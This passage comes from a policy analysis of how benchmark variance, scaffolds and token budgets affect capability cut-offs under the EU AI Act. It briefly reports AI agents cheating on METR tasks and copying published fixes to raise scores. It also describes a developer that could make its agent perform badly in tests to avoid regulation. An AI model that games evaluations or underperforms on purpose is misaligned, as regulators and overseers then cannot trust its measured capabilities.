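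This is stricter than the standard Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, which is only that agents are not "terribly underelicited". It also addresses part of the objection about extreme effort, because it ties the effort to a particular kind of user. But it doesn't set a token budget, a number of attempts or an amount of expert time. One developer might prepare for a lone criminal with $100 and another for a government agency with millions, and each could argue that it had matched the relevant attacker. The phrase "state-of-the-art" also means that a test that is sufficient this year may not be next year.

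The Code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. The safety chapter is also meant for models already in the systemic-risk class. In a statement on the same site, the chapter's chairs say they drafted it assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. If a weak test keeps a model out of the class, the developer never has to meet the stronger standard that might have revealed the mistake.

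As an alternative to a fixed budget, AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", which testers would find by raising the budget until the model stopped solving harder tasks. Two testers could then follow the same rule even if different models needed different amounts of money. The rule would still need a spending limit, because every model was still improving on Terminal-Bench and AISI's hacking tasks at the largest budget in the study.

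## How large the swings are next to a cut-off

If a cut-off is 50%, a five-point swing can decide whether the law covers a model that scores 48%, but it makes no difference for a model that scores 80%. The table compares the sources of variance in percentage points.

| Source of difference | Benchmark and study | Typical size | Largest reported size | Do more runs reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
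| Chance between runs | SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues | Standard deviation of 1.5 | 6.0 between the best and worst of ten runs | Yes |
| Choice of tasks | SWE-bench Verified, calculated from the same data | Standard deviation of 1.5 with 500 tasks | Standard deviation of 6.1 with 30 tasks | No, but more tasks do |
| Temperature | SWE-bench Verified, same study | 0 to 2 | 15.2 | No |
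| Prompt style | SWE-bench Verified and Pro, Kim, Gwon and colleagues | Up to 1.6 on bug fixes | 3.9 on feature requests | No, but more prompts do |
| Details missing from the prompt | Same tasks, same study | 4 to 8 | 8.9 | No |
| Scaffold | SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues | 1 to 8 | Nearly 48, on SWE-bench Verified Mini | No, but more scaffolds do |
| Time and memory limits | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gupta and colleagues | 4 to 9 | 11.9 | No |
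| Access to existing fixes | SWE-bench Pro, Gupta and colleagues | 1 or less | 20.7, in Cursor's test | No |
| Token budget | Five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues | 0.3 to 12 | 25, in AISI's example of hacking tasks | No |

The largest swings often come from small tests. The 48-point scaffold gap comes from a benchmark of 50 tasks, where luck alone can give the difference between two runs a standard deviation of up to 10 points. Among 20 pairs of equally good scaffolds, the largest gap on such a test could be around 20 points. Luck can't explain all 48 points, but it has probably inflated the figure. Careful measurements can also show large effects, such as Devstral-2's gap of almost 29 points between nano-agent and R2E-Gym.

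Adding up the rows would be a mistake because the effects interact. When Bjarnason and colleagues switched DeepSWE-preview from nano-agent to R2E-Gym, its score rose by 3.0 points at temperature 1.0 but fell by 1.2 points at temperature zero. The effects of time limits and scaffolds also overlap. GPT-5.4's scores on Terminal-Bench differed by 20 points between two scaffolds, but the gap closed when the agents had enough time, so counting both effects in full would count some failures twice.

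### A cut-off of 50%

Suppose a law covered every model that solves at least 50% of SWE-bench Verified. No law does, but the example shows how often chance would put a model on the wrong side. A model's true score here means its average over endless runs with one fixed setup. If the true score is μ, the cut-off is c and the standard deviation between runs is σ, the probability that the mean of n runs reaches the cut-off is

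P = Φ((μ − c) × √n / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested that assumption on each of their twelve configurations and found a significant departure in only one, though a test on ten runs would miss all but large departures.

With σ = 1.5 points and a true score of 48.5%, the model is one standard deviation below the 50% cut-off, so it reaches the cut-off in about 16% of single runs. The probability that at least one of five runs reaches it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. The mean of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.47 points and reaches the cut-off in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

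The table gives the probability that each kind of result is at or above the cut-off.

| True score | One run | Highest of five runs | Lowest of five runs | Mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.0% | 2% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 48.5% | 16% | 58% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 49.5% | 37% | 90% | 0.7% | 15% |
| 50.0% | 50% | 97% | 3% | 50% |
| 50.5% | 63% | 99% | 10% | 85% |
| 51.5% | 84% | over 99.9% | 42% | over 99.9% |
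| 53.0% | 98% | over 99.9% | 89% | over 99.9% |

On average, the highest of five runs is 1.7 points above the true score and the lowest is 1.7 points below it. If an agent's true score were 51.5%, a developer that wanted to avoid legal duties would have a 58% chance of getting at least one of five runs below the cut-off. It could report only that run, and every number in its report would be accurate. To detect this, an authority would have to know how many runs the developer had made in total.

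Averaging works well until the true score is very close to the cut-off. To keep the risk of a wrong result at 5% for a model whose true score is d points from the cut-off, the tester needs about

n = (1.645 × σ / d)²

runs. That is 3 runs at a distance of 1.5 points, 25 at 0.5 points and 609 at 0.1 points. For a model exactly at the cut-off, the result stays a coin toss however many runs the tester makes.

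On small tests, models with true scores much further from the cut-off have the same problem. On the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified in the European proposal, σ would be about 4.7 points if the mix of tasks stayed the same. The model with a true score of 48.5% would reach 50% in more than a third of single runs. Averaging ten runs would bring the standard deviation back to 1.5 points, but the average would still reach 50% about 16% of the time. These figures leave out task-sampling error.

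### When the tester can choose the scaffold

Suppose the model has a true score of 45% with scaffold A and 55% with scaffold B. With σ = 1.5 points, fewer than one run in a thousand would fall on the wrong side of the cut-off with either scaffold. If the developer tests with A and the authority with B, they will disagree almost every time. Ten runs each would make both more confident but wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the model has two true scores and the law doesn't specify which one counts.

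With one run, a model has at least a 5% chance of a wrong result if its true score is within about 2.5 points of the cut-off, a band 5 points wide. Averaging ten runs narrows this band to 1.6 points. If scores differ by 10 points between scaffolds, the choice of scaffold decides the result within a band 10 points wide, and more runs don't narrow that band.

Claude Opus 4.5's published SWE-bench Pro scores, 45.9% with SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, are on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off, although differences in budget or internet access may explain part of that gap. Devstral-2 is a clearer example. Bjarnason and colleagues ran it ten times with each of two agent setups at its usual temperature. It scored between 61.8% and 65.0% with nano-agent and between 32.2% and 37.0% with R2E-Gym. Each of the 20 runs would have given a clear result at a 50% cut-off, but the model would have been above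 it with nano-agent and below it with R2E-Gym.

### How far a few points move the European composite

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a cut-off that combines several benchmarks, which should make it less sensitive to an error in one of them. In their example, the cut-off is GPT-4o's composite score of 0.993. The nearest model below is Mistral Large, with 0.942, and the nearest above is Qwen2.5-72B, with 1.108. To check how sensitive the cut-off is, the table changes one benchmark score at a time, using their published scores and the weights in their equation.

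| Benchmark | Change in composite from 3 points | Points Mistral Large must gain to reach the cut-off | Points Qwen2.5-72B must lose to fall below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.078 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.098 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.069 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| HumanEval | 0.059 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| All four together | 0.305 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Mistral Large would cross the cut-off if its score on any one benchmark rose by three points. A better prompt that raised all four scores by half a point each would also be enough. Combining benchmarks reduces the error when the errors are independent, because some cancel out, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a prompt or token limit that shifts every score in the same direction.

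Even rounding matters at this scale. The paper prints its weights to two decimal places. With those weights, GPT-4o's scores give a composite of 0.977, below the 0.99 that GPT-4o is supposed to define. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the rounded weights, since rounding the constant, −5.25, can explain at most 0.005 of it. The same calculation understates the composites of Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B by almost the same amount. An authority could easily fix this by publishing more digits. But the paper suggests that developers put their own scores into the equation, and a developer using the printed version would get a result about half a GPQA-diamond point too low.

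For independent errors with a standard deviation of e on each benchmark, where e is a fraction of 1, the standard deviation of the composite is

e × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) = 5.16e

An error of one percentage point gives a standard deviation of 0.052, almost exactly the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. With a fixed cut-off, Mistral Large would be misclassified about 16% of the time. The 2.5-point errors that Hobbhahn and colleagues used in their first robustness test give a standard deviation of 0.129. Mistral Large would then reach the cut-off 35% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B would fall below it 19% of the time. In about half of all tests, at least one of the 32 models other than GPT-4o would be on the wrong side, although Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the ranking as a whole hardly changed.

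Hobbhahn and colleagues consider errors of 2.5 points large for these question sets, and probably larger than the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. That may be right, but 2.5 points would be a modest error for agent tests. If the equation included SWE-bench Verified with a weight of 2.5, similar to the four existing weights, a ten-point scaffold effect would move the composite by 0.25, about five times the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

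Their other robustness tests also compare whole rankings, using Kendall's tau:

| Change | Kendall's tau | Pairs of models that change places, out of 528 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of 5 points | 0.91 | 23 |
| Errors of 10 points | 0.82 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |

For errors of 10 points, the paper gives two values of tau, 0.7208 and 0.8182. The second is probably correct, since it corresponds to exactly 48 swapped pairs, while the first doesn't correspond to a whole number. When 20 of the 33 models were removed before the weights were calculated, tau was 0.98, so the weights don't depend much on which models the authority has tested.

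A benchmark could realistically be removed, because the proposal drops saturated benchmarks and its authors thought HumanEval might already be saturated. If the remaining three weights stay the same, removing any one of the four benchmarks changes which models score at or above GPT-4o's level. Removing MATH-level-5 puts Qwen2.5-72B below that level. Removing any one of the other three puts Mistral Large at or above it, and removing MMLU-Pro does the same for GPT-4o mini. Repeating the analysis would alter the weights, and two of Mistral Large's three leads over GPT-4o are very small, so the exact list could differ. Still, the set of regulated models can change even when tau is above 0.9.

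The authority could make misclassification less likely by placing the composite's cut-off in a wide gap between models' scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.779 and the next model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scores 1.337. With a cut-off halfway between them and errors of 2.5 points, each would be misclassified about 4% of the time. This works only until someone releases a model that scores inside the gap.

Newer models are also close together on a composite scale. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. An authority that used Astra or Fable 5.1 as the reference for the other would get opposite answers from the general index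 and the software one.

### Time horizons in months of progress

An interval of several hours is hard to judge without knowing how quickly models improve. If time horizons double every D months, the distance between two horizons in months of progress is

months = D × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12.5. The lower end is the same as METR's January estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Newsroom America's account of METR's November 2026 update gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. At that rate, the interval covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly 15 months of progress.

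The next table converts this difference and others described earlier. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR's evaluation (2026). The last row uses AISI's 80% horizons for hacking tasks, which may not double at exactly the same rate.

| Difference | Horizons | Doublings | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for GPT-5 | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.0 | 8 |
| 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3–66 hours | 3.6 | 15 |
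| 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8.5–55 hours | 2.7 | 11 |
| Defensible analyses of Opus 4.6's results | 5.3–12.0 hours | 1.2 | 5 |
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol counted as failure or success | 11.3–270 hours or more | at least 4.6 | at least 18 |
| Token budget of 2.5 million or 50 million | 2–14 hours | 2.8 | 11 |

Changing how cheating is scored shifts the time horizon by more months of progress than any of the three confidence intervals spans, and METR's intervals don't account for that choice. The number of months also depends on the doubling time. Opus 4.6's interval would span 11 months of progress if horizons doubled every three months and 22 if they doubled every six.

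Progress may have sped up. A METR review of Anthropic's internal data, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If a four-month doubling time shortened in the same proportion, Opus 4.6's interval would cover about eight months. But the review measured one company on its own benchmark index, and METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. The four-month figure may also already include some of the acceleration.

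Noisy measurements make the rate of progress hard to estimate. Timothy Lee points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The apparent acceleration could easily be chance, because the interval is 15 months wide.

The kind of task can matter more than any of these uncertainties. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with success rates on real work inside AI companies. After he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, the real-world horizons were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every four months, those gaps equal 20 to 21 months of progress.

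Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would account for about 3.3 of the five doublings. He concludes that the benchmark charts mislead about real work. In a law, "an 80% horizon of four hours" could therefore describe very different models, depending on whose tasks and whose working speed define the hours.

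### From percentage points to months

Swings around a cut-off expressed as a success rate can similarly be converted into months of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, or about 3.3 points a month. At that rate, a 1.5-point standard deviation between runs equals about two weeks of progress, and a ten-point scaffold effect equals about three months. These estimates come from OpenAI's own work, where the mix of tasks can change from month to month, so they give only a rough idea of how fast scores rise on a fixed test.

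The success rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. Fitting METR's curve to the two groups of tasks puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The curve also became flatter, so the implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. The 80% estimate is a long extrapolation from two data points, but it agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly. The same uncertainty in hours could therefore equal a few months of progress for a cut-off at 50% success and years for one at 80%.

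### Why the dispute moves to slower developers

Fast progress shortens the time that the leading models spend near a fixed cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is a 50% horizon of 24 hours, and a model's status is in doubt while its horizon is between 12 and 48 hours, a range of two doublings. The leading developer's models would cross that range in eight months if their horizon doubled every four months, and in four months if it doubled every two. After that, even a poor measurement would correctly place them above the cut-off.

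METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it has skipped some prominent models. If progress is fast enough, a developer may release a clearly stronger model before anyone has settled whether the previous one reached the cut-off. The top of the Epoch index has already changed since Astra led it with 166. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models now lead.

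But other developers keep reaching the same cut-off. A developer that is a year behind the leader and improves at the same rate enters the doubtful range in month 12 and leaves it in month 20. If its horizon doubles only every eight months, it stays in the range for 16 months. The leading companies also release smaller, cheaper models, which may reach the range long after their flagships have passed it. An authority with a fixed cut-off would therefore have to keep deciding close cases, and a growing share of them would involve companies with less money for tests.

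The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities implies a cut-off that rises with the best models. If everyone's models improve at the same rate as the cut-off rises, a developer far behind never comes near it, but one whose models stay just below the leaders could be within the margin of error with every release.

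## What the variance means for designating a model

In the EU, a close case would go through Article 52 of the AI Act, which sets out how a model enters and leaves the systemic-risk class. Suppose the developer of the invented model from earlier got the 58% score with a simple scaffold and the 63% score with its own coding tool, and that the weakest of the most advanced models scores 60%. Training the invented model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

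### From notification to reassessment

Under *Article 52*, as published online by the European Commission, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. Agent scores can't trigger a notification yet. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only training compute can do so until a delegated act adds another measure. The guidelines aren't binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

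If a delegated act added an agent score of 60% as a cut-off, a model could trigger the two-week deadline through run-to-run variance. Developers test a model many times before release, so one with a true score slightly below 60% would probably reach the cut-off at least once. The act would have to specify how many runs a result must be based on.

With its notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example by showing that it doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises developers to describe the tools they expect the model to use. Reporting only the 58% would be weak evidence, because a simple scaffold may have held the score down. A convincing file would include every run with its scaffold and budget, and would show that the leading models stay ahead on the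 same tasks in several setups. The burden of proof is on the developer, so if the file shows only that the scores are too noisy to tell, the presumption stands.

A dispute over the Digital Markets Act suggests how strong the arguments must be. That law presumes that platforms above certain sizes are "gatekeepers" with extra duties. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that doubts about the presumption should be enough for the Commission to open a market investigation, LexBlog reports. The EU's General Court disagreed. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, ByteDance hadn't substantiated its arguments well enough "manifestly to call into question" the presumption. The AI guidelines contain almost the same phrase. ByteDance contested this standard on appeal, arguing that the evidence need not be conclusive, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone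 looks small*. If the General Court's standard applies to AI models too, a developer could not win just by showing that its model's score might be below 60%.

The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides, so the developer can't postpone them by asking for more tests. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and give it access to the file. Evidence about setup could still change the outcome. If the Commission relied on the 63%, for example, the developer might show that its coding tool had internet access, that the agent had copied published fixes on some tasks, and that the score fell to 57% without them.

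If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if its information turns out to be substantially incomplete. Leaving out the 63% score could well count as incomplete. It's less clear what would happen if someone else later published a scaffold that raised the model's score to 66%, because the model would be the same.

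The Commission may need to run its own tests to check a developer's scores. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it can demand access to a model for an evaluation. The Commission may require a minimum response speed, which matters when a slow server can use up an agent's time limit. It may also request the model's weights, which would make fine-tuning possible. The developer must ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. However, these rules implement the Act's articles on evaluations and fines, and Article 52 doesn't mention such tests, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could use them to settle a disputed classification.

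If training had taken only 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, the same scores would help the developer more, because the Act would presume nothing about the model. The Commission could still designate it under the criteria of Annex XIII. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such models has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But the Commission, rather than the developer, would have to make the case that 63% was neither a lucky run nor the product of copied answers, so noise in the scores would favour the developer.

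A developer whose model the Commission has designated in this way can request a reassessment after six months, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Ten more runs with the old setup would make the score more precise, but they might not count as a new reason. A newly discovered fault in the benchmark would be more persuasive.

The developer's strongest argument for removing the designation may be that other models have improved. If time horizons double every four months, the leaders' horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months, so a model that matched them at designation would have about a third of their horizon by the time of the request. That doesn't make the model less dangerous. The Commission could also keep the designation because of other Annex XIII criteria, such as the number of users. If it does, the developer must wait another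 six months to ask again.

### Three rules for the same scores

An authority that wanted to use an agent score as a cut-off would have to decide how to treat uncertainty. Let x be the average score over n runs, c the cut-off and s the standard error, which combines task-sampling error with run variance:

s = √(σ²_tasks + σ²_runs / n)

The authority could designate a model if

- the average exceeds the cut-off: x > c
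- the lower 95% confidence limit exceeds it: x − 1.96s > c
- the upper 95% confidence limit exceeds it: x + 1.96s > c

The table applies these rules, with a cut-off of 60%, to six invented models. The test has 500 tasks, and σ_tasks and σ_runs are both 1.5 points, as in the earlier calculations for SWE-bench Verified. For simplicity, each model's average is the same after one run and after ten.

| Model | Average | Interval, one run | Interval, ten runs | Average rule | Lower-limit rule | Upper-limit rule |
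|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.0 | 49.8–58.2 | 50.9–57.1 | No | No | No |
| B | 56.5 | 52.3–60.7 | 53.4–59.6 | No | No | Only after one run |
| C | 59.0 | 54.8–63.2 | 55.9–62.1 | No | No | Yes |
| D | 61.0 | 56.8–65.2 | 57.9–64.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| E | 63.5 | 59.3–67.7 | 60.4–66.6 | Yes | Only after ten runs | Yes |
| F | 66.0 | 61.8–70.2 | 62.9–69.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After one run, the average rule designates three models, the lower-limit rule one and the upper-limit rule five. More testing helps the regulator under the lower-limit rule, because model E becomes designated, and helps the developer under the upper-limit rule, because model B no longer is. Under the average rule, more testing favours neither side in general, but it makes the result more accurate, which helps whichever side is right.

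The rule also determines who has a reason to pay for good tests. Under the lower-limit rule, a developer benefits from a small, noisy test. With one run on 30 tasks, even a model that scored 75% would avoid designation. Under the upper-limit rule, a model that scored 45% on the same test would be designated, so the developer would want more tasks and more runs.

Even with unlimited runs on these 500 tasks, task-sampling error would extend the interval 2.9 points either way. Models C and D would stay in dispute until someone added tasks.

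The upper-limit rule also covers many models that are really below the cut-off. A model with a true score of 58% would be caught 85% of the time after one run. Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. Suppose missing a model above the cut-off costs M, wrongly designating one below it costs F, and the probability that the model is above the cut-off is q. Designation is the cheaper mistake to risk if q × M > (1 − q) × F, or

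q > F / (F + M)

If the authority knows nothing about the model except its score, the average rule designates the model when q is above 50%, which is right if missing a model and wrongly designating one are equally bad. The upper-limit rule designates when q is above 2.5%, which makes sense if a miss is 39 times as bad as a wrong designation. The lower-limit rule designates only when q is above 97.5%, which makes sense if a wrong designation is 39 times as bad as a miss. A legislature that thought a miss was nine times as bad could replace 1.96 with 1.28 in the upper-limit rule, which would then designate when q is above 10%. Legislators who choose a 95% limit out of habit are committing to such a ratio, though few could name one with confidence.

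*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for certifying AI systems such as automatic brakes. A regulator decides what probability of failure is acceptable, and a statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is low enough, so uncertainty counts against the developer. It is useful that the rule separates the value judgement about acceptable risk from the measurement. But while the developer of a braking system passes by making it work well, the developer of an AI agent could avoid designation by making it work badly in the test, and a confidence limit can't detect that.

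All three rules also assume that the authority sees every run and that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. A developer that keeps testing until its upper limit falls below 60% will avoid designation more often than the 95% figure implies.

### One setup, the best setup or several

Confidence limits do not account for the gap between a score of 58% with one scaffold and 63% with another. An authority could remove the gap by prescribing a single scaffold, prompt and budget. Anyone could then repeat the test, and developers would know in advance what it involved. But the score could still be far below what the model can do, as it would be for Devstral-2 if the authority prescribed the R2E-Gym scaffold.

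The alternative is to count the highest score from any reasonable setup. This fits the purpose of a law about dangerous ability, because a capable attacker would also look for the best setup. But testers can always try another setup. Suppose the true scores from different reasonable setups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected best score is then 2.8 points above the average with two setups, 7.7 points with ten, and 12.5 points with 100. For a model that averages 50%, the expected best score would reach a 60% cut-off after about 30 setups. Real setups can't improve a score forever, but nobody knows in advance where the improvement stops. A law that only requires setups to be "reasonable" would support both a developer who stops after five and a regulator who asks for fifty.

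Requiring a set of setups is a compromise. In the invented example below, the authority tests the model with two scaffolds it prescribes and the one the developer sells to customers, each with three token budgets.

| Scaffold | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 48% | 55% | 58% |
| Standard | 51% | 57% | 61% |
| Developer's own product | 53% | 59% | 64% |

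Under a fixed protocol of the standard scaffold and 10 million tokens, the model scores 57% and falls below a 60% cut-off. If the rule uses the highest of the nine scores instead, the model is covered, provided a repeat run confirms that score. Averaging all nine gives 56%, but the average doesn't reflect any real user's setup, and a developer would benefit because the weak combinations lower it.

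Including the developer's own product makes it harder to hide a good scaffold, because customers would notice if the company sold them a deliberately poor one. The nine combinations also show whether the score is still rising at the largest budget, as it is here for all three scaffolds. But someone still has to choose that budget, and if it had been 10 million tokens, no combination would have reached 60%.

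The set would cost more than a single test. AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost $10 each on average, so running 500 tasks once with each of three scaffolds would cost $15,000 for the largest budget alone. That is 15 times the guideline in the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, but very little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Developers could also train their models on the prescribed scaffolds, so the authority would have to replace the scaffolds from time to time and might keep one secret.

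The EU has no required set of setups. The European Commission's guidelines say that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, and that its AI Office will work on a common approach if necessary. That approach could include a required set. This seems the best of the three options for a legal decision, because it puts a known limit on the amount of testing and still allows a fair test of what the model can do.

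### Whether a number should decide

Annex XIII already treats benchmark results as one criterion among seven. A reason to keep it that way is that many measurement problems can't be expressed as a confidence interval. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored cheating, so METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend instead. An authority with the same freedom could examine why two scores differ and decide which is more informative.

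The main drawback of this freedom is that developers can't predict the result. Two officials could weigh the same scores of 58% and 63% differently, and a developer might not know its duties until months after release. The authority could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons and applying them to later cases, but early cases would have no precedents.

A numerical rule lets companies work out their own status and treats equal scores equally. The EU's Digital Services Act uses such a rule, placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that the Commission designated the games platform Roblox, which had estimated its users at 46.6 million, 3.6% above the cut-off. The Commission can revoke a designation if a service stays below 45 million for a whole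 year, so a brief dip doesn't change its status. A capability trigger could include a similar buffer, such as designating a model at 60% and removing the designation only if the model stays below 57% in repeated tests.

But a numerical cut-off can also shift the argument to how to measure the number. The fashion retailer Zalando claimed that only about 30 million people a month used the part of its site covered by the law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court allowed the Commission to count all 83 million users because Zalando couldn't separate those who had seen information from outside sellers from those who had not. One count was well below the cut-off and the other well above it, as an agent's scores can be with two different scaffolds.

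The Commission had never adopted the delegated act that could have specified how to count users. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* notes that the court still rejected the claim that the duty was legally uncertain. Garot, in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, argues that this and two related rulings should oblige the Commission to set a single method. The case suggests that a numerical trigger can survive in court without a detailed protocol, though it doesn't show that this is a good way to regulate. An AI law has even more need of a published method, because users exist before anyone counts them, while an agent has no score until someone chooses a setup.

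### The argument against regulating models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid the problem by regulating companies instead of models. Their example trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They argue that the abilities and risks of an AI system increasingly come from its scaffold and the computing power used to run it, as well as from the model. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, though none would reach a cut-off alone.

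The variance in agent scores supports much of this. Hardy and colleagues could rank complete agents far more reliably than the models inside them. If the scaffold causes a 10-point difference, a law that attributes that difference to the model is odd.

Still, the model is the part that all these agents share. Once a developer releases its weights, they can't be recalled, and anyone can add a better scaffold. The legal question is then what the model makes possible with a good scaffold, and testing several gives at least a partial answer. A spending trigger would also miss a dangerous model from a company that spent $200 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the leading companies, and write that they have no very good answer to this.

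Another objection to capability triggers is that developers may avoid testing for dangerous abilities if finding one brings legal duties. The upper-limit rule can partly correct this, because a developer that tests too little gets a wide interval and is more likely to be covered. But a developer would still gain by running many tests with a weak scaffold, so the authority would also have to control the setup.

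Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, everything the same developer builds from one large training run counts as a single model. That avoids a new classification for every update, but versions of one model could then have very different scores.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears. A company trigger determines who must follow the rules, but regulators would still need to test what the company's systems can do, and those tests would have the same variance. A score five points too low might lead to weaker safeguards, but it wouldn't release the company from regulation altogether. In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a trigger for clearly exhibited, highly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if legislators drafted it cautiously. Such a trigger would work best for abilities that most models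 clearly lack and a few clearly have, because a few points of noise wouldn't change the result.

### What a compute count gets right and wrong

Training compute is much easier to measure than an agent's ability, but the measurement isn't exact. The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. The borderline model, estimated at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, could therefore have used anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵, and might not have crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. Any estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁵ leaves it uncertain whether a model crossed the threshold.

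Part of the difficulty is deciding what computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100, but it need not count the generation of publicly accessible data. Such a rule is arbitrary in borderline cases, but two engineers who apply it to the same records should get similar totals. Agent scores, however, may differ greatly between testers who use different scaffolds, even if no one makes a mistake.

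A developer can also estimate the count before training begins, when there is no agent to test. This lets an authority prepare early.

Its weakness is that the same amount of compute can produce very different abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in a Californian bill of that year. The count leaves out the compute that such reasoning models use after training. The EU guidelines also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, a method in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. A distilled model can therefore gain much of the larger model's ability and still have a low count.

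The 30% margin is small next to these omissions and to the gains Davidson and colleagues estimated from better prompts and tools. A compute count can place a model on the correct side of its threshold and still wrongly include it in, or exclude it from, the class the law should regulate. An agent test measures something much closer to what the law is about, but it may put the same model on different sides of the cut-off from one run or setup to the next.

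The AI Act uses compute to create a presumption and benchmark results to contest it. This works reasonably well for a weak model trained with a lot of compute, because its developer has a strong reason to submit the evidence. It works less well for a strong model trained with little compute. Nobody has to notify the Commission about that model, and its developer has no reason to volunteer a high score, so the Commission or its scientific panel would have to notice the model and show how capable it is.
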